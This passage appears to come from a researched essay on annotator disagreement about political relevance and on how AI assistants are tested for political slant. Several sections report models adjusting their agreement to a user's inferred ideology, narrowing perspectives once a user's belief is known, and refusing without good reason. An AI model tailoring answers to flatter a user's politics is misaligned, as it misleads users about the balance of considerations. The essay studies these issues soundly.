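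Crowdsourcing projects seldom ask for such reasons. Mathieu Valette's critique *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024) examines annotation as managed work and questions the concept of truth that perspectivists use. Both concerns apply to relevance labels. If a project pays ten people to tick a box and stores all ten answers, its researchers still don't know whether the right-wing annotators rejected argument A because of their values or because they disliked its conclusion.

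#### Does one label favour the larger group?

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting silences minorities and typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. One objection is that developers can recruit equal numbers from each group, or give the smaller group's votes more weight, and still publish one label. If eight annotators are left-wing and two are right-wing, counting each right-wing vote four times gives the two groups equal weight.

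Balancing the groups helps, but only up to a point. For argument A, the groups were equal in size, and the label still went against four of the five right-wing annotators because the left-wing annotators agreed more with one another. No weighting can make one label agree with both sides when they give opposite answers. Keeping the votes lets developers see the conflict and choose a rule openly, such as maximising the average score or the score of the worse-off group. It doesn't settle which side's answer to use, because a search engine that shows everyone the same list still has to rank A somewhere.

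#### What users gain and what it costs

Even accurate information about disagreement may be of little use to readers. Romberg argues that showing people the full range of annotators' opinions could confuse them, and proposes instead a single label plus a score for how subjective the item is, so that readers know when to rely on their own judgement.

Personalisation would go further, but traits are a poor basis for it. Lo and colleagues warn that models that use them may spread stereotypes. A person's own history seems to be a better guide. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a comment would change a particular Reddit user's mind. Profiles drawn from the user's relevant past posts raised the F1 score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.33 to 0.47. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well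 a model ranks comments that changed the user's view above those that did not, rose only from 0.65 to 0.68 for Llama and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. The study also tested whether comments persuaded users, not whether users counted them as relevant.

Some perspectives should not guide a system at all. Lo and colleagues give the example of white supremacists' labels for hate speech. Researchers might learn something from those labels, but a moderation system trained on them would harm the people it should protect. Conflicts over relevance are usually milder, but a developer would still have to decide whether to follow annotators who find every argument from a minority group irrelevant.

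Finally, researchers can't compare political groups without data on annotators' political views, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Some annotators will refuse to give this information, just as most of the Swiss readers refused to say where they lived, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

A model can group annotators without being given their politics or background. Community Notes infers viewpoints from ratings, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree. Their politics can still be exposed, however. X publishes the ratings of notes, so anyone can estimate where a rater stands. A relevance dataset with individual labels on political questions would allow the same inference, even without names and party affiliations.

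### Asking annotators what others would answer

An alternative is to get a less partisan label from each annotator. In their 2024 experiments, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans whether political statements were arguments, and then what they thought other participants had answered.

In the first experiment, 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans rated six statements from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). For each statement, they then gave a range they expected to contain the average rating of about 1,000 people, half from each party. Half the participants could win a bonus if the true average fell within their range, and a narrower range earned more. A range from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, earned 80% of the maximum. The bonus made no noteworthy difference.

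For the four statements that the researchers analysed, the average answers were:

| Statements | Own rating: Democrats | Own rating: Republicans | Prediction: Democrats | Prediction: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with a Democratic stance | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Two with a Republican stance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The gap between the parties shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 for the Democratic statements and from 0.12 to 0.03 for the Republican ones. In a second experiment, 330 people predicted each party's answers separately. The average of their two predictions again differed less between the parties than their own ratings did.

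The predictions narrowed the gap between the parties but were still inaccurate. Participants' own ratings of the Democratic statements averaged about 0.67, while the predictions averaged about 0.58. Both parties underestimated the ratings, largely because they exaggerated how strongly Republicans would reject these statements. Any method that moves answers towards the middle of the scale will also narrow the gap between the parties.

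Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues therefore checked how close small samples came to the average rating of all participants. With fewer than 19 annotators per statement, predictions came closer than the annotators' own ratings. If all the annotators came from one party, predictions were closer up to about 40 annotators. This is useful because most projects have one to five annotators per item. But the true averages were about 0.5 and 0.7, which suits a method that produces moderate answers. It would probably do worse on an argument that nearly everyone accepts.

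When a project needs a single relevance label, asking annotators for predictions could be a cheap way to reduce partisanship. It would not preserve disagreement, because A and B would both get 0.6 even if everyone predicted perfectly. Separate predictions for each party could tell A and B apart, but people tend to exaggerate political differences, which might make B look like A. The researchers also had to tell participants which groups to think about, so the method can't correct for a trait that nobody has thought of.

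### Predicting which arguments will divide people

Developers could also keep one label for most arguments and look for those that need more than one. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement about which human values, such as achievement or personal security, lie behind an argument. They used labels from four annotators and counted an argument as subjective for a value unless all four agreed.

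The researchers compared two approaches. The first predicted each annotator's labels and checked whether the predictions differed, much as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had done. Its F1 scores were between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. The second learned directly from past disagreements, without modelling individuals, and reached 0.71 with BERT and 0.80 with a Llama model. Part of this advantage may be because the researchers balanced the second approach's examples by adding paraphrases, which they couldn't do for the first. Their definition of subjectivity also includes disagreements caused by one annotator's mistake.

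Romberg's subjectivity score works in a similar way. A BERT model classified 1,127 passages from the transport proposals as objective or subjective with 74% accuracy. Always guessing "objective" would have been right 64% of the time, and a model given only the length of each passage reached 72%. The coders disagreed more about short passages, presumably because these left out details. Much of what the model predicted was therefore vagueness, which has little to do with the coders' perspectives.

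Neither method predicts who will disagree, so both would flag A and B alike. They could still reduce the number of verdicts needed to find out. Collecting 60 verdicts on each of 1,000 arguments, 30 from each side, takes 60,000 verdicts. If developers instead collected six on every argument and 54 more on each of the 200 that a model flagged as divisive, they would need 16,800. The best model in Homayounirad and colleagues' study missed about a quarter of the subjective cases, so developers should also collect the extra verdicts on a random sample of the unflagged arguments.

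## Testing AI systems on contested political questions: whose judgement sets the standard

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall cites his team's estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. An assistant writes one answer instead of returning a ranked list, so it chooses which arguments to mention. Developers and researchers test these answers for political slant, and every test depends on someone's view of what a fair answer contains. Hall and two colleagues recorded their raters' politics and found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing lean in most models. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models as graders, and their published accounts do not compare the grades with judgements by people from each party.

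### Where relevance enters a test of slant

Relevance first matters when an assistant searches for sources, because the search engine it uses may have been trained on relevance labels. It matters again when the assistant selects which considerations to include in its answer, and when a grader decides which omissions count as bias.

One answer from Hall's study shows how hard omissions are to judge. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The model recommended abolition because executions leave no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Users saw the answer as left-leaning, but they rated it as a whole, so they may have reacted to its recommendation rather than to what it left out. Raters who disagree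 about what punishment is for would probably also disagree about whether leaving out deterrence mattered.

### One question from votes to score

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on the question "Should the city limit rent increases?" Five left-wing and five right-wing raters first vote on which considerations a balanced answer has to mention. (The votes are invented.)

| Consideration | Side | Left: relevant | Right: relevant | In the answer? |
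|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants can stay in their homes | For | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Neighbourhoods stay mixed by income | For | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Landlords have more bargaining power | For | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Builders put up fewer flats | Against | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Landlords spend less on repairs | Against | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | No |
| Owners have a right to set their price | Against | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | No |

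A consideration goes on the list if more than half of the raters call it relevant. The grader then calculates

slant = |share of listed "for" points in the answer − share of listed "against" points in the answer|

so that 0 means balanced and 1 means entirely one-sided.

| Who votes | "For" points covered | "Against" points covered | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.00 |
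| Right-wing raters | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| All ten | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |

The same answer scores as perfectly balanced or heavily slanted depending on which list is used. If 30 of the test's 100 questions gave these results and the other 70 scored 0, the assistant's final score would be 0.00 with left-wing raters, 0.20 with right-wing raters and 0.15 with both.

Pooling the votes removes mixed neighbourhoods and owners' rights from the list, because each has strong support on only one side. An assistant that never mentions owners' rights then receives no penalty, although four out of five right-wing raters wanted the point included.

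### Raters whose politics are known

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans pairs of anonymised answers and asked about their partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

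Harrison reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies rather than seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, so both company counts must include some very small slants.

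The direction of the result is fairly secure because Democrats and Republicans agree on it. Suppose Democrats place a model 0.2 points to the left of neutral and Republicans place it 0.6 points to the left. The average lies between 0.2 and 0.6 whatever the mix of raters, so a different sample could change the size of the measured slant but not its direction. If Democrats instead placed the model 0.2 points to the right, the average would be neutral in a sample that was three quarters Democratic and left-leaning in one with fewer Democrats. This could matter for some models, because in a later run, on models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three of the five major models that Hall's essay compares.

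The study provides less evidence about relevance, because respondents judged slant and did not list what an answer should have included. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and better. Harrison notes that these answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and some also included strong arguments from both sides. Users may have been responding to the arguments or just to the cautious tone. An answer about rents could describe the issue as complex without mentioning owners' rights.

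Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. This is some evidence that people don't only want to hear their own side. However, if the same people judged both slant and quality, those who liked an answer may have been more inclined to call it fair.

### Tests that use models as graders

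OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five versions of the question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
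- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others
- refusing to answer without good reason

The fourth kind, "asymmetric coverage", depends most on judgements of relevance. It applies where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for just one side, so the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI based the criteria on its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and also wrote the reference answers it used to check the grader. The post describes no check against people whose politics were known.

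By this measure, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 responses were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

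Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), relies less on a list of required considerations. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as requests for persuasive essays on health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. This design can detect when one essay is more thorough than the other. It would miss an omission that affects both essays equally, and it could penalise a model for giving weaker evidence for one position when the available evidence for that position is weaker.

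| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison was not quite equal because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include a request for balance on political questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without such instructions.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a sample. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. These figures measure consistency. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude agreed with the human graders, or what the humans' politics were.

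Raw agreement also looks high when most pairs pass. If two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed, which is about the average score of the six models, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs by chance. The models' 92% agreement would then give a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.56, and the people's 85% would give only 0.17. The models would still be more consistent than the people, but neither group would be close to perfect agreement.

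### Newer tests and their yardsticks

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (June 2026), Kevin Schaul of *The Washington Post* reused questions from the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall study but limited answers to 30 words. A journalist marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The newspaper then had a model, gpt-oss-20b, classify repeated answers. The model's labels matched the journalist's 98% of the time, which shows that it reproduced one person's judgement but doesn't show that people across the political spectrum would share it.

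A 30-word limit also changes what the test measures. A model has to pick the most important consideration, so it may look one-sided even if it would cover both sides at normal length. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic who repeated the test reports that the share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the newspaper's style instructions. OpenAI also said it could not replicate the newspaper's findings.

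The choice of questions also affects which models score as balanced. One question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, so it scored as more balanced than models that simply answered no. The critic proposed keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule is clear, but it makes public opinion the standard for deciding which issues deserve two sides.

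Developers can also use such a grader to train a model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model compares each answer with one left-wing and one right-wing example and places it on a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing). A separate helpfulness score discourages the model being trained from giving noncommittal answers. The two examples determine where the middle is. If the left-wing example were at −4 and the right-wing one at +2 on a hypothetical scale from −5 (left) to +5 (right), the midpoint would be −1. Training would then pull the model towards mildly left-wing answers, which the judge would rate as balanced.

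Danish researchers took their standard from voting-advice questionnaires like Smartvote's. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), they asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests and mapped the statements along two political dimensions. This method locates the opinions a model states when asked, but does not show which arguments it would give a user who wanted to make up their own mind.

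| Test | Who set the criteria | Who judged | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Researchers asked about slant, and respondents used their own standards | 10,007 Americans, with results by party | People did the judging |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | OpenAI's own reference answers |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement among people, but not between people and Claude |
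| Schaul | *The Washington Post* | One journalist, then gpt-oss-20b | 98% agreement with the journalist |

### How model labels differ from human ones

Models that label political texts can share people's assumptions but apply them more strongly. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared how in-house experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, and two language models labelled 9,830 US news articles as left (0), centre (1) or right (2). The models were Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, the latter with and without extra training on such labels. Chatterjee then estimated how far the label moved when an article was more positive about a topic.

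All four sets of labels had the same partisan pattern on six topics. Praise for Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved an article's label to the right, and praise for Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or health care moved it to the left. When warmth towards Trump rose by one standard deviation, the experts' labels moved by 0.043 and Llama's by 0.106. GPT-4o-mini's labels also moved more than the experts' before its extra training, but moved by only 0.045 afterwards. In general, the effects were two to three times as large in the models without extra training as in the experts' labels.

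A grader with this habit might mark an answer as right-wing because it mentions one of Trump's successes, even if the answer covers both sides. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, since Llama matched the experts' labels better than the untrained GPT-4o-mini did, yet exaggerated most. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Llama also measured the articles' warmth towards each topic, which may have tied its labels more closely to that measure. The experts may have relied partly on what they knew about the outlet, which would make the wording matter less to them. Their labels are also a consensus, so nobody can compare left-wing experts with right-wing ones.

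Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that made the same mistake would rate balanced answers as left-leaning, and a developer who trained an assistant to reduce that apparent slant would push it to the right.

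### Answers built from politically framed sources

OpenAI left web search out of its test. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap by studying how models combine sources they have already retrieved. For each of 1,907 questions, a model received a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about the same event. Lai and colleagues then checked which of the articles' facts appeared in the answer, including facts that only one side had reported and that might sway readers.

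Five annotators, drawn from a group of ten, judged each fact in a sample of 594 one-sided facts after seeing it beside summaries of the other two articles. They could mark it as opinion-swaying, neutral, or already covered by another summary. Lai and colleagues dropped the "already covered" votes and labelled a fact biased if at least half of the remaining votes were "opinion-swaying". A fact with two votes for "opinion-swaying", two for "neutral" and one for "already covered" therefore counts as biased, although only two of the five annotators thought it was opinion-swaying. The rule labelled 102 of the facts (17%) as biased.

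Lai and colleagues describe the annotators' hours, pay and instructions but not their politics. This is a serious gap, because the label depends on what might sway a reader. Agreement was also modest. Their preferred kappa, 0.46, assumes that two annotators would agree half the time by chance. But annotators labelled the facts behind that figure "neutral" about three quarters of the time, which raises chance agreement to about 62%. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for this, is 0.29.

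A model then labelled the whole collection by estimating what share of such a panel would call each fact biased. It matched the panel's label better than a single annotator matched the other four (kappa 0.45, compared with about 0.35). It therefore reproduces this panel's judgements well, including any political lean in them.

The results on political direction are weak. Four models repeated a larger share of the biased facts in right-leaning articles than in centrist ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but each difference was within the margin of error. Newer models sometimes repeated the largest share from centrist articles.

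One training method meant to reduce bias cut the share of biased facts in Llama 2's answers from 7.9% to 2.6%, but it also cut the share of neutral facts the answers covered from 45% to 23%. A model can therefore look more neutral by saying less. A test of slant also has to measure what an answer leaves out, so someone must again judge which facts are relevant.

Lai and colleagues chose the three articles themselves, so their study does not test which sources an assistant would find. Finding sources is the step that depends most directly on relevance labels, and none of these tests covers it.

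### Government rules on neutrality

An executive order signed by President Trump requires the AI models that the US government buys to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", Schaul reports. Anthropic published its test while the administration was intensifying its campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

Hall noted in late 2025 that the mandate did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, which left open who would judge neutrality. An agency could accept a developer's own scores, hire experts or survey the public, and the rent example shows that these methods could lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. If officials judged neutrality themselves, the standard might change with each administration.

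Hall's essay cites the Fairness Doctrine, an earlier attempt to require balance. From 1949 to 1987, it obliged US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy instead. AI developers might respond to a vague rule in the same way, by training models to give short, evasive answers.

### Risks in the choice of judge

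#### A one-sided panel that passes for neutral

A panel with members from both sides can still produce a one-sided list. If eight left-wing and two right-wing people voted on the rent question at the rates in the table, owners' rights would get 32% of the votes and repairs 48%. Both would drop off the list, leaving the same considerations that left-wing raters chose on their own. The developer could still truthfully say that the panel included both sides. Publishing the scores separately for each political group would expose the problem, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's results by party do.

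#### Graders with a hidden standard

A written rubric does not fully determine what a model grader rewards. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude applied the same instructions to 250 prompts and differed most in grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but avoided the request, or when one side's answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs down. Neither standard is absurd, and someone who saw only the final percentage could not tell which one the grader had used.

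Hall objects to companies using their own models in this way. A model may miss a bias that it shares, and his team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. He also doubts that people will trust companies that grade themselves. Using a competitor's model would address only part of these concerns, since people in both parties thought most of the models in Hall's study leaned the same way.

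#### Choosing raters to get a better score

A developer who tries several panels or graders can publish the most flattering result without falsifying anything. If five equally defensible panels gave scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest score would on average be about 0.035 below the true mean. That is slightly more than the 0.031 gap between o3 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test. A developer could rule out such selection by naming the panel and the scoring rule before seeing any results, or by letting an outside body choose the raters.

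#### Answers that follow the user's politics

OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that its settings for tone and style "don't change the facts", but an assistant can still tailor an answer by choosing which facts to mention. A left-wing tenant might read about mixed neighbourhoods and bargaining power, and a right-wing landlord about repairs and owners' rights. Each could find the answer balanced. A test that used only like-minded raters would then reward the assistant for telling people what they already thought.

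Recent evidence suggests models respond to a user's politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* cites 2026 work in which models adjusted their agreement and confidence to match a user's inferred ideology in most conversations. It also cites a study in which revealing a user's belief reduced the range of perspectives in the model's answers.

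The paper's own experiments instead found a preference for left-wing users. When simulated left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position, models accepted the left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often. But the users gave different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The models may therefore have preferred certain reasons rather than certain people, which would be close to a political difference in what they count as relevant. The gap almost disappeared after the researchers trained a small Qwen model on political articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia created by Elon Musk's company xAI, but was 13.1 points after training on matching Wikipedia articles.

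How much this affects ordinary users is uncertain. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) tested seven models using six ways of indicating a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements and past conversations. Some of the questions were political. Direct statements produced larger differences between the answers given to different groups than subtler cues did, and the choice of cue could change which groups seemed to get different answers. The study did not vary users' politics, but its results suggest that experiments in which users name their party may overstate the differences that occur when a model has to infer it.

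### When disagreement is a factual error

If a test treats every rater's verdict as a perspective, it cannot mark a false statement as wrong. A group that rejects a well-established finding could make any answer that reports the finding look slanted. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that people may see an incorrect answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. His essay gives an example of misplaced balance from 2024, when Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

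Separating truth from relevance removes part of the difficulty. Raters should not vote on whether rent limits lead builders to put up fewer flats, because that is an empirical question. But people with different values can reasonably disagree about the effect's relevance, meaning whether it would matter to the decision if it were real. A test could therefore have specialists check the factual claims first and then ask a politically mixed panel which considerations an answer needs. A false claim might still belong in the answer if many people believe it and it would matter if true, but the assistant should then say that the evidence contradicts it.

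Someone must still decide when evidence is strong enough to settle a question. Hall calls this enormously difficult and asks companies to document when their models assert a conclusion and when they stay neutral. The specialists who decide may have political leanings too, so test developers should also publish the specialists' reasons and evidence, which, unlike a vote, others can check.
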